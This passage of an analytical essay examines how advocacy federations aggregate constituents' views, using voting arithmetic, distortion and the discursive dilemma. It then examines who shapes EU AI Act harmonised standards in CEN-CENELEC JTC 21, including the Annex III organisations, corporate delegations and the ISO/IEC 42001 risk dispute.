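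Marchetti also examined what changes an organisation's agenda. A share of women in the legislature 25 percentage points higher, about the gap between Colorado and Tennessee, was associated with one additional issue of this kind. That is a large effect when most groups had no such issues, though states that elect many women differ from other states in ways that are hard to adjust for fully. Groups that met legislators more often paid slightly less attention to disadvantaged constituents. Marchetti relates this to earlier research suggesting that policymakers can co-opt the organisations they deal with. Competition from other lobbying organisations also seemed to reduce attention, but *Consider the Context* (2015), the journal article she was summarising, reports that measures of the lobbying environment had surprisingly little effect overall.

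*Reliable Representatives* (2024), a draft paper by Nhat-Dang Do, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about organisations that lobby for racial minorities in California. Staff of the state legislature write an analysis of each bill and list the organisations that sent letters for or against it. Do used more than 250,000 of these analyses from 1997 to 2018 and identified 1,887 organisations working for Black, Latino or Asian people. He then counted letters on the issues that Strolovitch had assigned to such groups.

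About 9% of the Latino organisations' letters concerned welfare, the disadvantaged-subgroup issue, while less than 1% concerned affirmative action in education. For Black organisations the figures were 5% and 2%. About 2% of the Asian organisations' letters concerned violence against women, and 0.6% concerned state contracting for minority businesses. These organisations, Do suggests, have to show legislators that they speak for their whole community, and working for its poorest members is a credible way to do so. Anyone can look up the letters, which makes neglect of those members easier to detect.

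The setting explains much of why these counts seem to directly contradict Strolovitch. The 1996 ban covered government contracting as well as public education, so California's legislators probably introduced few bills throughout the period on the issues used to represent advantaged subgroups, which left organisations few to write letters about. In a better test, Do and his assistants classified every bill by whom it would affect. Organisations were again more active on disadvantaged subgroups' issues, but the gap was smaller.

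Letters are also a weak measure of effort, since the director who signed on to "other people's stuff" would have counted as an active supporter in this data. Do also added up letters from all the organisations of one type, whereas Strolovitch compared the activity of individual organisations. Both could be right if a few specialised groups write constantly about welfare while most groups seldom mention it. A legislature that receives everyone's letters would then be more likely to hear about welfare than a committee that hears from a single federation.

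Do also compared the organisations' positions on 19 policy questions with those of 2,000 survey respondents. He placed both on one scale and measured how much their distributions overlapped, with 1 meaning they were identical. Black organisations overlapped somewhat more with Black men who had more education (0.77) than with those who had less (0.69). Latino organisations overlapped less with Latina women who had more education (0.36) than with those who had less (0.42). Most of the differences were small, so the organisations' positions did not strongly favour the better-off. But an organisation can hold a position without working on it, and people who share a position may not need the policy equally. For example, two women may both want cheaper childcare, but only one may need it before she can take a job.

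Practice may also have changed since 2000. Do found more activity on disadvantaged subgroups' issues from the later 2000s onwards. In a recent conference abstract, *Intersectional Advocacy and Activism in Time and Under Stress*, Strolovitch lists about 20 works that describe the same neglect, but notes that a growing number of organisations now claim to take an explicitly intersectional approach. She asks whether their work has changed along with their language. Her original figures are about 25 years old, so they don't measure what organisations do now.

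### What the better organisations do

Some organisations in Strolovitch's study did much better than others. She collected their practices under the name "affirmative advocacy", and the Scholars Strategy Network summary lists four:

- They use special decision rules to bring disadvantaged subgroups' issues onto the agenda.
- They keep strong ties with state and local groups that are closer to those constituents.
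- They make sure that people from disadvantaged subgroups are among their staff and board members.
- They show better-off constituents how their interests are tied to those of worse-off ones, and oppose discriminatory attitudes among the public.

A decision rule is probably the easiest of these for an umbrella organisation to copy. A federation with time for five AI issues a year could reserve one for a problem that mainly affects its worst-off constituents, even if few members ask for it. This would counter the tendency to call such problems narrow, because nobody would have to prove that the issue was a common concern.

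The evidence that these practices work is suggestive at best. Strolovitch drew them from organisations that were already doing better, and concern for their poorest constituents may have led those organisations both to adopt the practices and to do more for those constituents. *Intersectional Advocacy*, Margaret Perez Brower's 2023 report for the Center for American Women and Politics, adds some support. She interviewed 43 leaders at four American organisations that represent survivors of gender-based violence. Three of the organisations pressed governments to connect separate policies. For example, an immigrant woman whose partner uses her legal status to control her needs immigration law and domestic violence law to work together.

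Perez Brower then surveyed 234 organisations working on gender-based violence. Organisations were more likely to take up connected issues such as immigration, poverty and housing if they collaborated widely with groups in other fields, considered their leader's race or ethnicity important to their work, or had more government grants and fundraising income. The first two findings resemble Strolovitch's practices, and the third suggests that organisations also need money to take up these issues. But the organisations described their own activities at one point in time, and the survey did not measure whether survivors were better off. A stronger test would follow organisations before and after they adopted a decision rule, and compare them with similar ones that did not.

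### From welfare reform to AI

None of these surveys asked about AI, so applying their results to it is an inference. The inference is reasonable because AI produces many problems that no single organisation clearly covers. The Dutch warehouse worker's shift software, for example, ignores her nursery's closing time. Her union might leave childcare to women's organisations, while those organisations might leave shift software to unions. Both could support a right to have automated decisions explained, which seems like a common concern, but an explanation would not change her shifts.

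Caution is also needed because Strolovitch and Marchetti studied American advocacy groups, and the two European umbrella organisations Schnyder studied represented their members' issues fairly well. ETUC's committees for women and for young workers already resemble some of the affirmative advocacy practices, but they can help with AI only if they see a draft in the short time before the task force sends its comments.

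Researchers could adapt Strolovitch's survey to AI quite cheaply. For a federation of unions, the majority issue could be the right to an explanation, the advantaged-subgroup issue could be the use of chatbots in professional work, and the disadvantaged-subgroup issue could be shift software for hourly workers with children. The unions and the federation would both rate their activity on all three issues. Comparing their answers would show whether any neglect of the hourly workers began in the unions or in the federation's secretariat. Surveying the workers too would help, because officials' estimates of how many people an issue affects may be wrong.

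Even this survey would miss cases where an organisation is active on an issue but takes a position some of its constituents reject. Suppose a disability federation campaigns to ban AI from job interviews because the software marks down people with unusual speech or facial movements. A wheelchair user who has watched interviewers lose interest when she comes through the door might prefer the software. The federation would score 5 for activity, and her objection would not appear in the results.

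## The arithmetic of deciding in stages

An umbrella organisation can lose information about what people want even when every member organisation asks all its constituents and counts their answers honestly. Each member passes on only the result, which holds less information than the individual answers, and the next level up has nothing else to work with. Invented federations with round numbers show how large the loss can get. Real federations seldom decide so mechanically, so the numbers show limits and tendencies and are not forecasts.

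### Majorities of majorities

Suppose a federation of nine organisations with 11 people each, 99 people in all, has to decide whether a manager should approve late changes to shifts. Each organisation adopts the view of most of its people, and the federation adopts the view of most of its organisations. Six people are a majority in an organisation and five organisations are a majority in the federation, so 30 people can decide the matter even if the other 69 disagree.

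If nine such federations form a larger one, five of them can carry a vote, so 150 of the 891 people (about 17%) are enough to win it. Each further level of the same kind cuts the necessary share almost in half again.

This happens only if the 30 people are distributed with six in each of five organisations and none in the other four. Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002) estimated how often a milder version would occur by chance. *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election* models votes between two options in groups of equal size. If every voter tosses a coin, the option that wins in most groups loses the overall vote about 16% of the time with three groups, and about 20.5% of the time with many. In a second model, support within each group is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100%. The conflict then occurs 12.5% of the time with three groups, and they estimated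 about 16.5% for large odd numbers of groups. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) called that limit unlikely, but the central limit theorem gives one in six (about 16.7%), very close to the estimate.

Both models describe an evenly divided public. A clear lead for one option makes conflicts much rarer when there are many groups. For example, Feix and colleagues considered 51 groups whose support for the leading option ranged evenly from 42% to 62%, an average of 52%. Conflicts occurred about 7% of the time. Raising the whole range by one point reduced this to about 1.5%.

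*Inversions in US Presidential Elections* (Geruso, Spears and Talesara, 2022) estimated that when the popular vote is within one percentage point, its loser has about a 40% chance of winning the presidency. American states differ in population and in electoral votes per inhabitant, which the simple models ignore, but the members of a federation also differ in size.

The joint council of 18 French towns in and around Caen looks more like an umbrella organisation. In 2001, left-wing parties won 54% of the vote across the towns but only 26 of the council's 70 seats. The right won 58% of the vote in Caen itself and took all 26 of Caen's seats. Over 14,000 left-wing voters in Caen therefore added no seats to the left's total.

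### Vetoes, silence and weighted votes

Many federations look for consensus instead of voting. Suppose one objection is enough to drop an issue, and each of *n* members independently objects with probability *q*. The probability that the federation can take a position is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 5%, that is about 36% for a federation of 20 members and 13% for one of 40. The larger federation looks more representative, but it can take a position only about a third as often.

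If each objection needed a second member's backing, the issue would survive much more often, 74% of the time with 20 members and 40% with 40. But a member with a serious grievance could no longer stop a text that harms only its constituents.

Vetoes also change which issues get through. If each of 20 members has a 1% chance of objecting to an issue, it survives 82% of the time. If each has a 20% chance of objecting, it survives about 1% of the time.

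If a federation counts silence as consent, a text can go through because nobody spoke. Suppose a draft harms the constituents of three of the 50 members, and each of the three has a 0.1 probability of replying. There is a 73% chance that none of them replies (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and the secretariat records no objection. If the probability of a reply is 0.6, that chance falls to 6%. At the lower reply rate, the draft would have to harm the constituents of 22 members for the chance that none of them replies to fall below 10%.

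Small losses also add up between levels. If a complaint has an 80% chance of getting through each of three steps, from a worker to her union, from the union to the national confederation, and from there to the European federation, it will reach the European federation only 51% of the time. This can happen even though each organisation passes on most of what it hears.

Weighted votes can have a similar effect to stacked majorities. Suppose an organisation uses the scale that gives the largest contributors five votes each, medium ones three and small ones one. If it has four large members, five medium and 30 small, the nine larger members can outvote the 30 small ones by 35 to 30.

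Whether that is a loss depends on what the contributions measure. If members pay according to how many people they represent, the nine may represent most of the constituents, and the weights bring the result closer to what a vote of all the individuals would produce. If members pay according to their budgets, the weights may well move it further away. The statutes alone can't settle this, because a federation's large members can be rich, populous or both.

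### Strength of preference

A vote counts a mild preference the same as a strong one. Computer scientists measure the resulting loss of benefit with a ratio called distortion, which is the total benefit of the best available option divided by that of the option a procedure selects. The ratio is 1 when the procedure selects the best option, and 2 when the best option would have given people twice as much total benefit as the one selected.

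Researchers often compare benefits by assuming that each person has one unit of value to divide between the options. Suppose a federation has three groups of three people. Option A would require the software to explain each shift it assigns, and option B would require a manager to approve late changes.

| Group | Value of A to each person | Value of B to each person | Group's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
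| First | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 1 | A |
| Second | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 1 | A |
| Third | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | B |
| Total | 2.4 | 6.6 | A, by two groups to one |

The distortion is 6.6 divided by 2.4, or 2.75. Either of two changes would have prevented it. If all nine people had voted together, B would have won by five votes to four. If each group had added up benefits instead of counting votes, B would have won in all three, since B is worth 1.8 to the first group and A is worth only 1.2.

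With two options, the worst-case distortion in a single majority vote is about 3. Just over half the people might prefer A very slightly, valuing both options at about 0.5, while everyone else cares only about B. A wins, but its average benefit is about 0.25, compared with 0.75 for B. With three large groups of equal size, A needs to win only two of them, and the worst case rises to 5. With very many groups it approaches 7, so voting in stages can more than double the worst case, but with only two options it can't increase it without limit.

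More options allow much larger losses. Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris (2019), in *The distortion of distributed voting*, worked out the worst cases for *m* options and *k* groups. The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each person's values add up to 1.
- The groups have equal sizes and equal weight.
- Nobody uses a lottery, and the option that wins the most groups wins overall.
- Ties can go either way, so the worst case includes unlucky ones.

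Suppose there are *m* options and *k* groups. If each group knows exactly how much its people value each option and picks the one with the highest total, distortion is at most 1 + *mk*/2. If each person only names a favourite and the group picks the one named most often, the limit is 1 + 3*m*²*k*/4. With four options and three groups, the limits are 7 and 37. The examples that reach these limits need more options than groups, so they don't apply to the federation in the table.

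The 7 comes from a case in which every group knows exactly what its people want. People in the first group value all four options at about 0.25 and pick A by a tiny margin. People in the second group want only B. People in the third value C at just over 0.5 and B at just under 0.5, so they pick C. A, B and C each win one group, and the tie goes to A. Adding up the average value per person in each group gives about 0.25 for A and about 1.75 (0.25 + 1 + 0.5) for B, which is seven times as much. The federation chooses an option that hardly anyone wanted over one that two groups would have been happy with, because the third group had no way to report that B was nearly as good as C.

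A cleverer rule for combining the groups' choices doesn't solve this. *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris, 2023) showed that if groups report only their winners, no other rule without a lottery makes the worst case grow more slowly with the number of groups and options. When groups know exact values, the proof also assumes that a group always picks an option that all its people like best, as most groups surely would. To solve the problem, the groups have to report more than their winners. A federation could ask each member group for its second choice and how much worse that choice would be.

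These are worst cases, and ordinary ones are much milder. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues also ran simulations with real ratings of eight jokes, drawing 100 people at a time and dividing them into groups at random. When people voted for their favourite joke, distortion was only 3.7% higher with five groups than with one, and 6.4% higher with 25. But when the researchers tried 100 random divisions each time and kept the worst, average distortion was 4.81 with five groups, compared with 1.05 with one group.

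Federations probably fall somewhere between these results. People don't join unions or charities at random, since warehouse workers join with other warehouse workers and parents of disabled children with other such parents, but nobody has arranged the groups to produce the worst outcome either. Jokes are also a low-stakes test, because few people have much to lose from hearing the wrong one.

The limits also depend heavily on how one models preferences. Another approach places people and options on a map of opinion, where an option suits a person less the further it is from her. Distortion is then people's average distance from the chosen option divided by their average distance from the best one. *The Distortion of Distributed Metric Social Choice* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris, 2021) found that the worst case for this average no longer grows with the number of groups or options.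 It is 3 if the groups know the exact distances, and between 7 and 11 if they know only how each person ranks the options. *Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting* (Abam, Kareshki and colleagues, 2025) did not narrow that range, but showed that drawing lots at the second stage can lower the limit to 5 − 2/*k*, where *k* is the number of groups. For three groups, this is 4.33.

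The map rules out many extreme cases, because two people who are both close to one option can't be very far apart on another. This seems a fair description of a dispute about how strict a rule should be. It fits less well when a rule would decide whether one worker keeps her job but wouldn't affect the colleague next to her.

### Reasons that do not add up

Officials often want an organisation's reasons as well as its position. Combining reasons can cause a separate problem, the discursive dilemma, even when every individual is consistent.

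List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate it with a company owned by its employees. The employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They have agreed that the sacrifice is justified if the danger is serious, the measure effective and the loss of pay bearable. Three of them judge as follows.

| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
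|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee rejects the sacrifice for a good reason, but a majority disagrees with each of those reasons. If the group votes directly on whether to buy the guard, it refuses. If it votes on the three questions and acts on what the answers imply, it buys the guard even though no member wants to pay for it.

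The answer an official gets from a federation can therefore depend on how she asks. If she asks whether the members support a draft, they may all say no. If she asks about it clause by clause, each clause may win a majority. Both answers are honest, but she could easily mistake the second for support for the whole draft.

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, the combined claim that both are true, and its denial. They wanted the group's judgements to be complete (it takes a view on every claim or its denial), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). No procedure can guarantee all this while meeting three conditions:

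- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed individual views.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which view.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on each claim depends only on what individuals think of that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

A group has to give something up. It can drop anonymity by letting a board settle the contradictions, roughly as many companies do, or drop systematicity by voting on the reasons and letting the conclusion follow. But members may disagree about which claims are the reasons. An employee who is sure she can't afford the sacrifice might revise her views on the other questions to fit.

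The group can also endorse only the claims with overwhelming support and stay silent on the rest. List and Pettit report that, with *k* claims, requiring a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* keeps the group consistent. The employees face four claims, so they need more than three-quarters, which for three people means unanimity. They would refuse to give up the pay rise but endorse no reason for refusing.

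An official who receives only the refusal can't tell that a better guard might persuade the first employee, better evidence of the danger might persuade the second, and a cheaper guard might persuade the third.

The problem can also build up over time. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. A majority may oppose those cuts even though the earlier votes seem to require them. An umbrella organisation that has passed resolutions for years can end up in the same position, especially if different members attended each meeting.

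### What the arithmetic leaves out

All these calculations treat people's views as fixed, but real members can change each other's minds. The warehouse worker might win over colleagues who like late swaps by telling them about her nursery's closing time. Discussion doesn't automatically remove the discursive dilemma, since the three employees had discussed the guard before they voted. But it can help if it leads people to disagree along a single line, for instance from those who want the least regulation of AI to those who want the most. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that the dilemma disappears if people can be lined up so that, for each claim, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the middle person on every claim, so its judgements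 are as consistent as hers.

Even then, deciding in stages can miss the middle view. In the federation of 99 people, that is the view of the 50th person along the line. If each of the nine organisations adopts its middle member's view, and the federation adopts the middle one of those nine views, it can end up with the view of the 30th person.

Bargaining can recover some of the lost information about how strongly people hold their preferences. In the federation of three groups, the third cares intensely about a manager's approval, while most people in the first only slightly prefer an explanation. The third group could support the first on another issue in exchange for its vote on this one, and both might be better off. But a group needs something to trade and someone to negotiate, so the members least likely to reply to a draft are also the least likely to make a deal.

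The calculations for vetoes and silence also assume that members act independently, but members with similar constituents often object together. If 40 members form eight blocs of five that always agree, and each bloc has a 5% chance of objecting, an issue has a 66% chance of avoiding a veto instead of 13%. Correlation also makes it more likely that no harmed member replies. If the three members harmed by a draft all fail to reply for the same reason, such as having no policy staff, the chance of hearing from none of them rises from 73% towards 90%.

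*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using this kind of mathematics, called social choice theory, throughout the development of AI systems, from deciding whether to build one to choosing its training data and objectives. It suggests that advocacy organisations and other intermediaries with technical expertise could represent the public in these decisions. It also stresses that democratic governance involves more than combining preferences. A rule can treat intermediaries' submissions fairly without treating the people they represent fairly. In the federation of 99, for example, the nine organisations have equal votes, but 30 people can still overrule 69.

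### When stages do no harm

If there are two options and a simple majority decides each vote, a federation whose groups all agree reaches the same answer as a single vote of all their members, because a majority in every group is a majority overall. The same is true with more options if each person votes for one favourite and the option with the most votes wins.

It is not true of every voting rule. Under instant-runoff voting, people rank the options, the option with the fewest first choices drops out, and its supporters' votes move to their next choice until one option has a majority. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) analyses elections in which every group picks an option that loses when all the groups vote together. It takes only two invented groups of 15 people to produce one:

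- In the first group, six people rank C first and A second, five rank B first, and four rank A first and B second. A drops out, and B beats C by nine votes to six.
- In the second group, eight people rank B first and seven rank A first, so B wins immediately.
- In a joint vote, B has 13 first choices, A has 11 and C has six. C drops out, its six votes go to A, and A wins by 17 to 13.

Lotteries can make stages harmless in a different sense. Suppose a federation picks one of its groups at random, with each group's chance proportional to its size, and that group picks one of its people at random and adopts that person's favourite option. Everyone then has the same chance of deciding as in a single draw from the whole membership. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris proved this for a wider family of lotteries. In their simulations with the joke ratings, however, the lotteries chose worse options on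 average than ordinary voting in stages did, because a random person's favourite is often not a very good choice for everyone else. It also seems unlikely that a federation would tell the Commission it had chosen its position on AI by lottery.

A simpler method is for each group to report its vote counts instead of just the winner. If the three groups choosing between an explanation and a manager's approval had reported votes of 2–1, 2–1 and 0–3, the federation could have added them up and found that B led by five to four. This works through any number of levels, provided that nobody reports a narrow majority as unanimous.

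## Standards committees for the EU AI Act

Technical standards for the AI Act also pass through several stages of decision. The Act leaves much of the detail to these standards. For example, it requires the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but doesn't specify how much risk that is. Companies can show in other ways that they obey the law, but following a harmonised standard is easier, so most probably will. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with questions like how easily a toy catches fire. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites two researchers' observation that the EU has never before used such standards to show compliance with fundamental rights.

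### From the request to the Official Journal

Under EU law, a harmonised standard is one that a European standards body adopts at the European Commission's request. The Commission sent two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, its request for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and amended it in 2025. The request covers subjects such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The two bodies must also report every six months on how they have helped small companies and civil society to take part. The Commission set this out in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

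JTC 21 has five working groups. Experts there speak for themselves or their employers, not for their countries, and they look for consensus. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they don't draft or vote.

Meanwhile, each national standards body runs a "mirror committee", whose members discuss the European draft and agree on a national position. When the draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national body without joining it, though some countries stop accepting comments before the European deadline. A formal vote normally follows. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object afterwards.

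| Stage | Who can speak | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Organisations the Commission consults, including ETUC and three others with the same status | The Commission |
| Drafting | Experts in the working groups, with Commission officials as observers | The experts, by consensus |
| National position | Members of the national mirror committee | The same members, by consensus |
| Public enquiry | Anyone in a member country | National standards bodies |
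| Formal vote | National standards bodies; ETUC and the three others can attach an opinion | National standards bodies |
| Assessment | Commission staff | The Commission |

Besides relying on ETUC, the Dutch warehouse worker's union confederation can therefore join the Dutch mirror committee and try to change how the Netherlands votes, but that requires another expert.

### Four organisations for four categories

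The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation recognises four kinds of interest that large companies would otherwise crowd out, and one organisation speaks for each. Small Business Standards (SBS) represents small and medium-sized companies, ANEC consumers, ECOS the environment and ETUC workers. People in standards work call them the Annex III organisations, after the annex that contains the criteria they have to meet. (The AI Act has an Annex III of its own, an unrelated list of high-risk uses of AI.)

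All four can send experts to the working groups and attach non-binding opinions to drafts, but none of them can vote. Some use these rights more than others. According to the Commission, ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group and set up its own task force on AI and consumers in April 2025. ETUC chairs the task group on inclusiveness, which it started with SBS in January 2023, and takes part in several working groups. ECOS, which represents environmental interests, seems to follow the work without joining the technical discussions much, even though one of JTC 21's projects is a set of guidelines and metrics for the environmental impact of AI.

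The EU pays for much of this. In an average year, ANEC receives €1.37 million in operating grants, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, while SBS receives €1.65 million in grants for specific activities. The total is about €4.2 million, of which ETUC gets less than 9%. This money has to cover all their work on standards, and AI is a small part of that work.

Sources disagree about whether this is enough. The Commission's own evaluation of the regulation, published in June 2025, found that EU funding mostly offset the organisations' costs. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the funding is often insufficient and that experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. Both accounts can be true. An organisation that joins a committee only when it can afford to, as ETUC does, will have most of its costs covered because it spends nothing on the meetings it misses.

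Each category is also broad. A small company that builds recruitment software wants few documentation requirements, while one that buys the software wants its supplier to document everything, because the buyer may have to answer for the results. SBS represents both, so like any umbrella organisation, it has to settle or avoid the disagreement before it addresses JTC 21.

Some people affected by AI don't fit any of the four categories. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that biased algorithms have falsely accused thousands of people of benefit fraud in countries including the Netherlands, the UK and Australia. People accused in this way are not dealing with the authorities as consumers or workers, and neither are asylum seekers whose applications an AI system helps to assess, or people the police identify by face recognition. These are hardly marginal cases, since the AI Act treats law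 enforcement, migration and justice as areas where AI can be high-risk.

Other organisations partly fill the gap. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists Equinet (a network of national equality bodies), the 5Rights Foundation (which works on children's rights online) and ForHumanity among the participants in JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen that November. Staff of SaferAI, another non-profit, came as members of national delegations. The Commission has funded some projects to help such groups take part. But the regulation doesn't guarantee that anyone will speak for asylum seekers or benefit claimants, and an organisation representing one of the four recognised categories can easily assume that a problem belongs to one of the other three.

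### Two counts of who takes part

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's experts. Even Commission officials with access to the committee's online platform can see only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. Two attempts to count the experts have produced apparently opposite results.

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 on their profiles or whom others described as taking part, and added a few from conference pages and similar sources. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

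The second count comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness task group sent out in March 2025. The Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, and the Commission did not give the exact shares or the number of people who answered.

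The difference between the two counts could depend largely on how consultants were classified. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with industry because, it argued, companies often pay them and they don't have to declare whom they work for. A self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire might well choose "independent". If all 24 consultants had done so, companies would account for only 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, and up to 62% would fall into the Commission's other groups. Both counts could therefore accurately describe the same people.

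Each method also has its own bias. Consultants seem more likely to list their membership online than civil servants or union officers, because advertising a seat on the committee that writes AI standards brings consultants clients and gains the others little. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to think that some kinds of expert were more likely than others to list theirs. The questionnaire might be biased the other way, since experts who care about inclusiveness have more reason to answer questions about it.

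The LinkedIn sample was also incomplete. It covered 143 experts, but the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 were involved. If there were exactly 200, including everyone in the sample, between 39% and 68% could have come from companies and consultancies, depending on who the other 57 were. The Commission did acknowledge to the Observatory that industry still made up the majority of participants. Either the composition had changed by the time of the questionnaire, or the Commission was now using different categories.

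A better count would still not show who has influence, because many experts on the list do very little. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work there and at most five wrote standards. A committee could have a majority of academics and public officials and still take most of its text from three company experts. Equally, a few determined people from civil society could have influence far beyond their 9% share, and those Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed thought they were making a difference in the working groups.

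Neither count includes the people who decide how each country votes. Corporate Europe Observatory looked at the few national bodies that publish the membership of their AI committees. In France more than half of the members came from industry, 18% were academics and researchers, and 4% came from civil society. In Britain, whose standards body still belongs to the European system, two of the 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands 30 of the 52 members came from industry, and the committee included more branches of Philips than civil society organisations. On these figures, civil society was less well represented in the national committees, which control the votes, than in the working groups, whose members can be outvoted later.

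### Companies in several delegations

A company with offices in several countries can join the standards body in each of them. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled an expert defending a comment by an expert from another country who worked for the same company. Another expert described people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, which looked like consensus, though "they all have the same line manager."

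Because voting happens in stages, a company that wants to remove a clause needs to persuade enough national committees, rather than most of the experts in Europe. In some of those committees, only a handful of people do the work. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that a large company could send its best people to Germany and France and "then echo everywhere".

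ETUC has a similar structure. Its members include national confederations in 42 countries, more than the number of voting national bodies, so unions could in principle argue the same point in nearly every mirror committee, but they lack the experts to do so. The Commission's evaluation also reports that Annex III organisations think fragmented participation at national level reduces their impact at European level. Paying for union and consumer experts in ten or fifteen national committees might therefore achieve more than paying for another expert in a working group.

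Multinationals also hold some of the leading positions. When Corporate Europe Observatory published its investigation, Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Microsoft hosted JTC 21's plenary in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the Turin plenary that November. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position that the national committee agreed on. But the head is usually also one of the people with the most time to shape that position, and one expert said a delegate can "abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object".

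Small organisations lose time at the start as well. An expert from a non-profit said that it took nine months just to get access to documents, while some other participants had worked on standards for twenty years. ETUC's Natalia Giorgi described consolidating all the feedback while taking part in meetings as a full-time job. AI tools should make the reading easier, since they can now summarise a long draft in minutes, but they can't shorten the wait for access or let one person attend two meetings at once.

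Most of this evidence comes from just over ten interviews, several of them anonymous, by an organisation that campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it would be weak on its own. But JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed on the record that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". A doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), also found a similar imbalance in interviews with JTC 21 experts about how they drafted and negotiated the standards. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams because their employers could afford it. Academics and civil society experts were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money.

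Besides having more hours, a team can send one member to the working group on risk and another to the one on cybersecurity, and both can warn colleagues when a definition agreed in one group will cause trouble in another. A lone expert has to choose one group and may miss important decisions in the others.

Gornet also found that the standards bodies avoided hard choices about values by keeping their texts so general that they risked repeating the ethical principles they were supposed to turn into technical requirements. This kind of loss affects everyone. Umbrella organisations do much the same when they adopt lowest common denominator positions. A requirement that software be "fair" satisfies every expert in the room, but the warehouse worker can't use it to challenge her shifts.

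### A dispute about the meaning of risk

Some drafting happens before JTC 21 starts, because European standards often adopt or adapt international ones. ISO and IEC, the international counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, have their own joint committee on AI. On JTC 21's autumn 2024 progress chart, more than a third of the standards under development were highly or very highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. Seven of the ISO/IEC standards had a named editor, and six of those editors represented companies. The Annex III organisations have no automatic right to attend the international meetings, and Dornier estimated that attending would double the resources they need.

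ISO/IEC 42001 illustrates how this can succeed or fail in shaping a European standard. The standard, published in 2023 and edited by a Microsoft employee, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. One expert who sat on both committees said that large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act.

The trouble with ISO/IEC 42001 was that it defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas in the AI Act risk means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If shift software gives pregnant workers fewer hours than their colleagues, this matters to a company managing its own risk to the extent that it could lead to lawsuits, resignations or bad publicity, and the company may weigh those against the money it saves. Under the AI Act, the discrimination is itself the risk that the company has to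 deal with, whether or not anyone finds out.

The argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled that it was unsuitable for meeting the Act's requirement because its purpose and understanding of risk were fundamentally different. The experts agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted and depart from the rest. The result was EN 18286, the quality management standard on which ETUC's task force commented. In November 2025, European standards bodies also opened a separate enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary European standard. Companies may therefore use both, but only EN 18286 is meant to show compliance with the Act.

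This is good evidence that large companies don't always get what they want in JTC 21. It is less clear that the umbrella organisations were responsible. Experts in the committee objected, but they could rely on the wording of the Act and on the Commission's power to refuse to recognise the standard. That backing is available only where the law is reasonably clear. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard as long as the content meets the legal requirements. On questions the Act leaves open, such as how much bias is acceptable, an umbrella organisation has to persuade the working group without that backing.

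SBS's position is also evidence that large companies don't control everything. Although it has no vote, SBS convenes the working group on operational aspects, which is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that an AI system meets the requirements). These are some of the most important standards, and the convenor judges when the group has reached consensus. But SBS represents companies too, and a small developer may agree with Microsoft more often than with ETUC about the cost of paperwork. A small-business convenor therefore protects against domination by large companies without necessarily helping workers or consumers.

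### Six late drafts

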